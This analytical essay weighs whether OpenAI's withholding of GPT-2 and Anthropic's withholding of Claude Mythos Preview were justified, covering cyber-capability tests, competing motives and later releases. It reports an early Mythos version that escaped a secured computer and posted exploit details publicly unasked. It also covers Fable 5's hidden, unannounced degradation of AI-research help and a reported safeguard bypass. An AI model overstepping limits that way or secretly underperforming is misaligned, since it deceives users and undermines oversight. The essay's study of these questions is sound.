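Critics had attacked the decision from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked at Nvidia, argued that it put academics at a disadvantage and would not stop a well-funded propaganda agency from building its own copy. Howard shared her concern about who would be excluded. He was also sure that someone would use the technology maliciously, and thought defenders needed the same tools to respond. OpenAI's experiments partly support his view, since detectors trained on text from small models did badly on text from large ones. But the company had published sample text from all four model sizes in May, so researchers could train detectors on the large model's output without having the model.

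Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought the threat was exaggerated. He said that much fake news is copied and pasted and that spam filters look at signals such as a sender's IP address as well as the wording. This was a good objection, and OpenAI later accepted part of it. Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured by platforms' reliance on metadata, because better fake text alone would not get past their detection.

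Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which does limited harm because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date, so his position was closer to the company's than the tone of the debate suggested. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. In a tweet collected by Packt Hub, the researcher Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the company got to inflate its work, block replication and talk about saving the world. OpenAI did benefit from the attention, but this does not show that it withheld the model to get it.

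OpenAI replied that release was irreversible, and that it was also practising for stronger systems. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This defence is hard to refute, because practice can be worthwhile even if the model is harmless. The February announcement had already described the decision as an experiment in publication norms, so the defence was not an afterthought. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

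### Was OpenAI wrong?

The warning looks wrong as a forecast about GPT-2. OpenAI had found no serious misuse by November 2019, and The Decoder later reported that the feared harms never materialised. Clark himself, by then at Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that people had made "some very confident claims" based on GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark comparing the episode to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

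The broader forecast about cheap machine-written text has held up better, though the harms have been uneven. By 2026 the maintainers of the Linux operating system had gone through a period of receiving security reports that were obviously machine-written and wrong. One of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, recalled this "AI slop" as more funny than worrying. Persuasion could be a more serious problem. Fortune (2025) reported that studies had found chatbots highly persuasive, though in one benign example, conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation, a risk that had been among its main reasons for withholding GPT-2.

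Whether the caution was reasonable depends on what OpenAI knew in February 2019. It had impressive samples, advice from outside experts and no published study of readers, detectors or likely abusers. As Rao complained, this did not show that the model was dangerous. But waiting a few months to find out had fairly small downsides, and a release could not be undone. These reasons made the delay defensible, at least until the Brown model appeared.

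OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributes it to an old assumption that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had since left OpenAI, rejected this account. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that none of the caution depended on that assumption and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof that would let it keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

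Developers largely abandoned GPT-2's precedent of releasing one model in ascending sizes and instead kept their strongest models on their own servers, behind safeguards. This approach works only as long as the weights stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access.

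People still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm when a company withholds a model. The case is a good reason to ask for evidence, but one mistimed warning about a weak text generator is little evidence about the dangers of a much stronger system. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could point to specific flaws the model had found in widely used software, while OpenAI had no comparable evidence in February 2019.

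## Did the evidence support holding back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was so much better than earlier models at breaking into software. The company published a system card, a long post by its security researchers and a page about Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in critical software. The safety rationale in these documents depends on the model's ability, the danger of releasing it to everyone and the benefit of a delay, and the evidence is much better for some of these points than for others.

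### The partners and the policy

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It limited partners to cybersecurity work and monitored them, but did not block suspicious requests, since defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to offer equally capable models to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could catch the most dangerous outputs.

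No capability threshold required Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In the card's section on that policy, the company assessed chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It covered hacking in a separate chapter. Anthropic therefore withheld a model that its policy would have allowed it to release, but this also meant that no published test result required the company either to release the model or to withhold it. As with GPT-2, an outsider could not have worked out in advance what would lead to a release.

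### What Anthropic showed

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities and build exploits for them in every major operating system and web browser. It had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human help after the first instruction. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

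Anthropic could describe very few of these flaws, because over 99% of them were still unfixed. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document that let anyone confirm later that the document hasn't changed. The hashes show that Anthropic had written the documents by 7 April, but not that the flaws are real or serious. To judge that, readers had to wait for the documents, which Anthropic promised to publish within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

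The claim of thousands of *serious* flaws also relied on the model's own severity ratings. Professional reviewers checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sent the reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, so agreement on the rest could be lower.

The most quoted figure comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered in the browser's JavaScript engine, and had it try to build an exploit five times for each group. It succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* described the result as "181 usable attacks", which is too generous because almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed, and the test left out the sandbox and other defences that protect real Firefox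 users. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the model generally made only partial progress. It still beat the earlier models. The test is good evidence of a jump in exploit-building ability, but we can learn little from it about the danger to someone browsing the web.

Another of Anthropic's tests, on up-to-date software, supports the same conclusion. In about 7,000 attempts on open-source programs, Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused a crash more severe than the two mildest grades only once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs. In a harder test by an outside group, however, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox.

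### The UK government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. In one set of challenges, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. AISI also tested whether the model could take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. This requires 32 linked steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

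Mythos Preview's three completions in ten runs are consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, but if three completions had fallen at random among the twenty runs, all three would have landed on the same model about one time in five. The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead, because every run contributes to it.

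AISI then received a newer version of the model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished Cooling Tower, a network modelled on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 runs, which the first version had never done. Either improvement alone could easily be luck, but together they make a real improvement fairly likely, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, found the same difference across other tests. Glasswing partners had been using the newer version since April, so the first UK results probably understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic was withholding.

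Both simulated networks were easy targets in important ways. They had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI gave it access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, AISI capped the amount of text the model could process in each run, and performance was still improving at the cap.

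### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Most of the technical sceptics accepted that Mythos Preview was capable but doubted that it was special. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this on flaws that Anthropic had showcased, giving the faulty code to small, cheap models, most of them with open weights. Fort founded AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Two other security companies soon ran their own versions of the test with different starting points. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each flaw. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also began with the right file, but had the models divide it into sections and examine each one.

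| Test | What the models received | Flaw in FreeBSD (another operating system) | Flaw in OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview | The whole project | Found, and built a working exploit | Found, in a search of a thousand runs |
| Semgrep, five models, eight attempts each | The right file | No full identification; GPT-5.4 came closest, in 2 attempts | No full identification |
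| Vidoc Security, two models, three attempts each | The right file, in sections | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 0 of 3 |
| Fort, eight models, one attempt each | The faulty function, with context or a hint | 8 of 8 | One in full, one in part |

Fort's test was much easier than the job Mythos Preview did. A model given a single function and a question about its security has little to read and a hint that the function may be flawed. A model searching an operating system has to choose which parts to examine and find the real flaw without raising too many false alarms. When Fort, prompted by a critic, later showed the models the *repaired* FreeBSD function, only one of seven consistently recognised it as safe, and three raised a false alarm in all three runs. A model that called every function dangerous would also have passed the original test. Fort acknowledged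 these limits and did not claim that small models could run the whole search alone, though many people who cited the test did.

Semgrep's failures don't settle the matter in Anthropic's favour. A model that finds a flaw in one attempt out of ten would miss it eight times in a row about 43% of the time, and Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The method also matters, since Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's attempts on the full file but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. In Vidoc Security's attempts, the model chose which sections to examine, so nobody pointed it to the faulty lines. This is the best evidence the sceptics have. It shows that a model already on public sale could, with competent elicitation, find some of Anthropic's showcase flaws once it was looking at the right file. But both models got only part of the way on two other flaws, in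 the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

None of the three companies built a working exploit, so their tests did not cover the ability that worried Anthropic most. Fort asked models to reason about an exploit but gave them no tools to test their ideas, and Vidoc Security did not attempt one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that exploit-building was one of the main reasons for the limited rollout. But the Project Glasswing page had led with the thousands of flaws the model had found, so the sceptics were responding to a claim that Anthropic had advertised. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the model and the three companies sell security products that look better if the model matters less.

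### How far ahead was it?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available by early June, was about three months ahead.

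Other comparisons had made the two models look equal. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests close to saturation. A harder test, ExploitBench, separated the models clearly. The LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos Preview reached the most severe level of exploit on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws in a browser engine, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

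The evidence on *finding* flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations published 142% more high-severity and critical flaws than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. That could reflect a better model, but Glasswing also paid for a lot more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This would still save human reviewers a lot of time.

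Results differed greatly between projects. Mozilla attributed 271 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in Firefox in April to Mythos Preview, but the model found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, but according to Fort's reply to the essay, AISLE found six more vulnerabilities there after the Mythos scan. If so, the model missed flaws that were still there to find. Curl is only one project, and much smaller than a browser, so this result can't cancel out the Firefox one, but it does make it harder to accept that the model was a general leap in finding flaws.

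The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities, since independent tests agree with the company's own results. The published evidence also shows that the model was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but not how much better it was than its predecessors at the same cost. Phil Venables, a security expert quoted in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), said that companies without access could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities".

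### Would general access have been dangerous?

Criminals were already using weaker models. Understanding AI cites a Bloomberg report that a hacker used Claude to steal millions of tax and voter records from the Mexican government, and an Amazon report that Russian hackers used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls. A model that builds exploits cheaply would plausibly make such people more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This suggests that the model makes non-experts more capable, but it is an anecdote about engineers at an AI company. A controlled comparison of novices using Mythos Preview with novices using older tools would have been much stronger evidence.

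GPT-5.5 was much worse at building exploits than Mythos Preview, so its release without a catastrophe, which sceptics pointed to, is weak evidence that Mythos Preview would have been safe to release. The evidence is also limited because only a few weeks had passed, and victims often discover a breach long after it happens. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview were widely available, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

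The published case for holding the model back is weakest in explaining why Anthropic didn't release it with safeguards. Anthropic could have offered the model to everyone with filters that blocked hacking requests, as it did with a later model in June. In April it said it still needed to make progress on such safeguards and would try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. The system card's chapter on hacking describes classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, but doesn't report how often they would stop an attacker. Readers therefore had to take Anthropic's word that the safeguards weren't ready, although they could see why releasing the model without them would be risky.

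Anthropic wrote that the decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking ability, which leaves room for other reasons, including the model's conduct. When a tester told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message, it did so, then posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic found the final version better behaved. Understanding AI wrote that the company might still fear accidents among ordinary customers and probably lacked the computing power to serve so large a model widely. The danger of misuse was still a reasonable inference from the tests, and Anthropic did not need proof of a coming disaster to justify a short delay. But it did not estimate in its documents how many more attacks would follow a release.

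### The release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic widened access in steps. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, joining the roughly 50 that had started in April. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. It gave a separate model, Claude Mythos 5, to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview.

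Fable 5 came with classifiers for high-risk subjects, including hacking and biology. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the system blocks Fable's answers on those subjects and usually has the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 reply instead. Anthropic said it had tested the classifiers extensively against jailbreaks. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, attributed the timing to "us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place", and conceded that they might block some harmless requests at first.

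Anthropic changed its position within weeks. In late May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, it was still keeping the Mythos class from the public because safeguards had not kept pace with capabilities. The safeguards could well have been nearly finished by then, so the two statements don't contradict each other. But the launch figures gave little indication of what had improved in those few weeks. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable's own answers, which shows how seldom the filters interrupt ordinary users but is almost no evidence of how well they stop a determined attacker.

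The release does not show that the April decision was a mistake or a pretence. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to offer such models widely once it could safeguard them. It also kept restricting the hacking ability itself. In October it opened a three-tier access programme through which security professionals could apply to use its strongest models with fewer blocks.

### What the delay achieved

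The general public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. Security researchers usually give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so many of the flaws that Anthropic found in April could still have been unfixed in June. Nine weeks could not have made the world's software safe for a release without safeguards. If the delay helped defenders, it was mainly because Anthropic kept withholding the hacking ability after June, and that withholding depends on the filters working.

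Some partners made good use of their early access. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. It also reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both are large companies with paid security teams, but volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond. eWeek reported that by late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

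Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the flaws found, but it is a poor guide to how many have since been fixed. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger after five months, found many discrepancies, and said the published data still covered only a small fraction of the findings. VulnCheck still considers tools like Claude extremely valuable for finding flaws.

The count in May was low partly because the customary 90 days had not run out and some fixes never get a public notice. It also left out what partners repaired in their own products. Still, Anthropic said that month that the main limit on progress was how quickly people could verify, report and fix flaws. Giving a model to more defenders doesn't remove that limit, and can add to the backlog. A longer delay would have helped mainly if somebody had also paid enough people to work through that backlog.

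Withholding Mythos Preview could delay the spread of its capabilities only for as long as Anthropic kept its lead. On Epoch AI's central estimate, ordinary progress would have brought other developers to the same level by about November 2026. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated at the highest level on its own scale of hacking ability. Open-weight models were improving too. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher had already used one of them, Kimi K3, to find new vulnerabilities in real software. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* found that, on one class of web flaw, the later Claude Opus 5 caught 38% of the flaws and Mythos caught 14%, with a similar share of false alarms.

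This fits Anthropic's forecast that such abilities would soon spread and that defenders should start early. Partners who could fix their own software quickly got a head start of some months. Open-source maintainers, who still had hundreds of reported flaws to fix in late May, probably benefited much less. None of the published evidence measures how many attacks the delay prevented.

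## Can safety reasons be told apart from commercial and political ones?

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it kept a strong hacking tool from criminals. It also won weeks of attention and avoided the cost of serving an expensive model to the public. One restriction can serve both safety and profit, so benefits like these don't prove that a safety reason is a cover, as critics often assume. A pharmacy that locks up its opioids protects both its customers and its stock. The danger may be real even when the company benefits, but the benefit gives it a motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to examine its evidence more closely.

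Accepting a commercial disadvantage does not prove that a company is sincere about safety. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the charge that the regulation he favours would help his own company. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue. Such rules would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against small rivals, but they would also bind its large rivals, so Anthropic could still benefit overall.

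### Comparing predictions

Outsiders can't observe motives, but different motives tend to produce different decisions. A workable test is to write down what each explanation predicts about timing, price, who gets access and what ends the restriction, and then compare the predictions with what happened. An observation helps only if the explanations disagree about it:

odds of safety over profit afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation if safety) ÷ P(observation if profit)

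Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would vet its buyers 90% of the time if it feared misuse, but only 30% if it merely lacked computing power. Seeing it vet its buyers should then triple the odds that it fears misuse rather than merely lacks computing power. If it would hold a press conference in either case, seeing one should not change those odds.

The formula treats the explanations as alternatives, but decisions often have several reasons. When they do, it is more useful to ask whether the company would have made the same decision without the danger, and whether it would have done so without the commercial benefit. It is also best to write the predictions before the outcome is known, because it is easy to adjust an explanation to fit events afterwards. Anyone who applies the test to 2025 and 2026 now has this problem, so the results should be given somewhat less weight.

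### OpenAI's delayed open-weight model

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, saying it needed time "to run additional safety tests". A company might also postpone a model because it is disappointing, or because a rival has just released a better one. If safety testing was the reason, OpenAI should be able to show new tests it ran during the delay, and they should cover what strangers could do by retraining the model. A company that delayed for either of the other reasons would be less likely to run such tests.

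OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and published such tests with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as an attacker would and trained the model further to make it as dangerous as possible, a method they call "malicious fine-tuning". For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them while it could browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on break-in challenges like those that AISI later set for Mythos Preview.

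The retrained versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other companies' open models, and on most of the tests at least one of those models scored about as well as gpt-oss or better.

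OpenAI therefore had an inability claim and a marginal-risk claim. The inability claim is backed by unusually good elicitation, since few attackers can train models as well as OpenAI can. But it also relies on OpenAI's own rating of o3, and retraining methods will improve while the weights remain public. The marginal-risk claim has a small exception, because Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models.

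OpenAI's researchers wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". This fits the stated reason for the delay better than the alternatives, but does not rule them out. OpenAI may have planned the tests before July, and a company can use the same few weeks to test a model and to polish it.

### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview?

Critics of Anthropic's decision offered two main explanations other than safety. On the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession* that the real constraint was hardware. A month later, Lee (2026) reported in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation had grown louder, although Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. Others suspected that the company wanted publicity before selling shares to the public.

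| Explanation | Timing | Price | Who gets access | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse | Starts when tests show the danger | Low or free for defenders | Organisations that maintain critical software, including some that can't pay | Working safeguards; an unguarded version stays restricted |
| Shortage of computing power | Lasts until capacity catches up | High, to hold down demand | Whoever pays most | A cheaper model or more hardware; guarded and unguarded versions open together |
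| Publicity before a share sale | Close to fundraising | No clear prediction | Famous names | A launch while interest is high |
| What happened | Nine weeks between the announcement and a public version | High, with free credits for partners, then about half as much in June | Technology giants, a large bank, security companies and open-source groups | New safeguards and a lower price at the same time; the less guarded version stayed restricted |

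Anthropic was short of computing power. In Emily Chang's Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, or about 1.8-fold per quarter, but that its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The Information reported that Claude had become less reliable as server capacity fell behind demand. It also quoted a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally made public before announcing Mythos. According to the draft, the model was very expensive to serve and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", a condition unrelated to danger.

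Anthropic later denied that capacity was the problem, but its denial was about adding partners, not about releasing the model to the public. In late April the company wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the Trump administration objected. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. A spokesperson told Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing "bringing additional parties in". Anthropic could easily have had enough capacity for 120 organisations and far too little for the general public. By late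 April the government, as well as Anthropic, was also keeping the number of partners down.

But a shortage does not explain the form of the restriction very well. A company that lacks capacity can raise its price until demand falls to what it can supply. Anthropic vetted its customers, confined them to security work and gave them free credits, none of which a shortage requires. The free credits are the weakest evidence of the three, because they can also win future customers.

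The list of partners is weak evidence either way, because several of them fit both the safety and the commercial explanation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia run or supply much of the world's computing, so defenders would want them involved, but Chang also named them among Anthropic's biggest backers. JPMorgan Chase is a bank whose failure would be a disaster, and it is also a valuable customer. The Linux Foundation fits the safety explanation better, since it looks after important open-source software but is unlikely to be a major source of revenue.

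The end of the restriction is more informative. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with new safeguards and at a much lower price. The Batch's *Behold Mythos!* put the price of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at around half that of Mythos Preview and twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore met both of the conditions it had set, one in public and one in the leaked draft, at about the same time, so the date alone can't show which one mattered. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, and Anthropic sold only Fable 5, the version with the new safeguards, to the public. If capacity had been the only reason for the restriction, Anthropic would have had no reason to treat them differently.

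By June, then, the fear of misuse was a real reason for restricting the hacking ability. The motive in April is less clear. Anthropic would probably have withheld a model without safeguards even if it had plenty of computing power, but the cost gave it less reason to release one with safeguards quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. This fits the safety explanation, but it also raises the question of why the company had not done so sooner.

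### The charge of publicity

The decision attracted attention. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders on the day of the announcement to discuss the risks. Later in April, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reported that Anthropic was exploring a share offering and had attracted investors at a valuation of $800 billion. Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor, complained that Anthropic named the model, decided who could use it and decided "what story gets told about it".

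The publicity explanation predicts little that the safety explanation doesn't, since anyone who warns of a danger wants people to listen. Claims made purely for publicity would be more likely to fail independent testing, and the claims about building exploits did not fail. But true claims can also make good publicity. Malik's complaint is also too strong, because the UK government and several partners published their own findings.

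Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, according to the published summary of Chang's interview. This is plausible, since the company could not sell its best model widely, but he is not a neutral witness. The timing fits a commercial motive for the release at least as well as one for the restriction. Anthropic confidentially filed for its share offering just over a week before it launched Fable 5, and a company in that position would want its best model on sale. Commercial pressure usually favours release, so outsiders should look for it when a restriction ends as well as when it begins.

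Rivals' progress also favored release. At an event in New York on 5 May, Amodei guessed that other American developers were one to three months behind (Lichtenberg 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). The nine-week delay falls within that range. Once others can match a model, withholding it does less to prevent misuse and loses the company more sales.

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

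A new dispute began within hours of Fable 5's release. Its 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced AI, such as designing the systems that train large models. The Batch quotes the card's list of methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Users who asked about hacking or biology saw a notice that a weaker model was answering, but those who asked about AI development got a worse answer without any notice.

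Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The figure is weak evidence about the limits' effect on competition, because the people who build advanced AI are a tiny share of users. Anthropic's reason for using technical limits was to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", because only honest users would have obeyed written rules.

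Several critics saw an attempt to hold back rivals. Jeremy Howard, who had also criticised the GPT-2 decision, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for advanced AI research. He argued that frontier AI would therefore keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

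Howard's observation would count heavily against Anthropic if the company had aimed to slow AI research everywhere. But Anthropic has long argued that careful developers need to stay at the front so that careless ones don't lead, which would justify limiting outsiders and not itself. A company that wanted only to protect its market would do the same. So when a company's theory of safety requires it to stay ahead of its rivals, who gets access can't show whether it is acting for safety or for competition. Offering full access to vetted safety researchers outside the company would be stronger evidence of a safety motive, because Anthropic would give up some of its advantage and, by its own argument, add little danger.

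The secrecy is easier to judge. It had a possible safety purpose, since an adversary who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the request or switch to another model. But it also deceived honest users whom the filter caught by mistake. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease could get worse help with the AI part of their research. The hidden limits could also have led outside evaluators to underestimate Fable 5's skill at AI research if they tested the public version and missed the relevant paragraph in the system card.

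By 10 June, Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The company warned that the change might mean more mistaken refusals. Its quick reversal suggests that secrecy was not essential to the safety case, but it is weak evidence about the motive for the limits themselves, which stayed in place. The Batch still objected to the limits and compared them to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications.

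### The government shuts down Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which limit who may receive a sensitive technology. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

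According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The warning had come from Amazon, whose researchers had tested the model. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Bessent personally. Sacks said the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined.

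The most detailed public account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. Its first statement described a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. If so, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no help beyond what other models already offered. A better version of the trick might still have reached Fable 5's stronger abilities.

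The shutdown also had an obvious political explanation. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military's use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If the shutdown was part of that fight, we would expect the government to single out Anthropic and relent after it made concessions. If the motive was security, we would expect the government to treat similar models the same way and lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

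The way the shutdown ended fits both explanations. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that also mistakenly blocked ordinary coding more often. It also promised the government early access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned both the progress on risks and the promised cooperation. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. The new filter can't fully explain the decision on Mythos 5, because the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to trusted users.

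The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that nobody could fix the supposed flaw, because a model good at repairing code inevitably reveals where the code is weak. Anthropic later found a fix that satisfied officials, but the extra blocks on ordinary coding suggest he was right about the difficulty.

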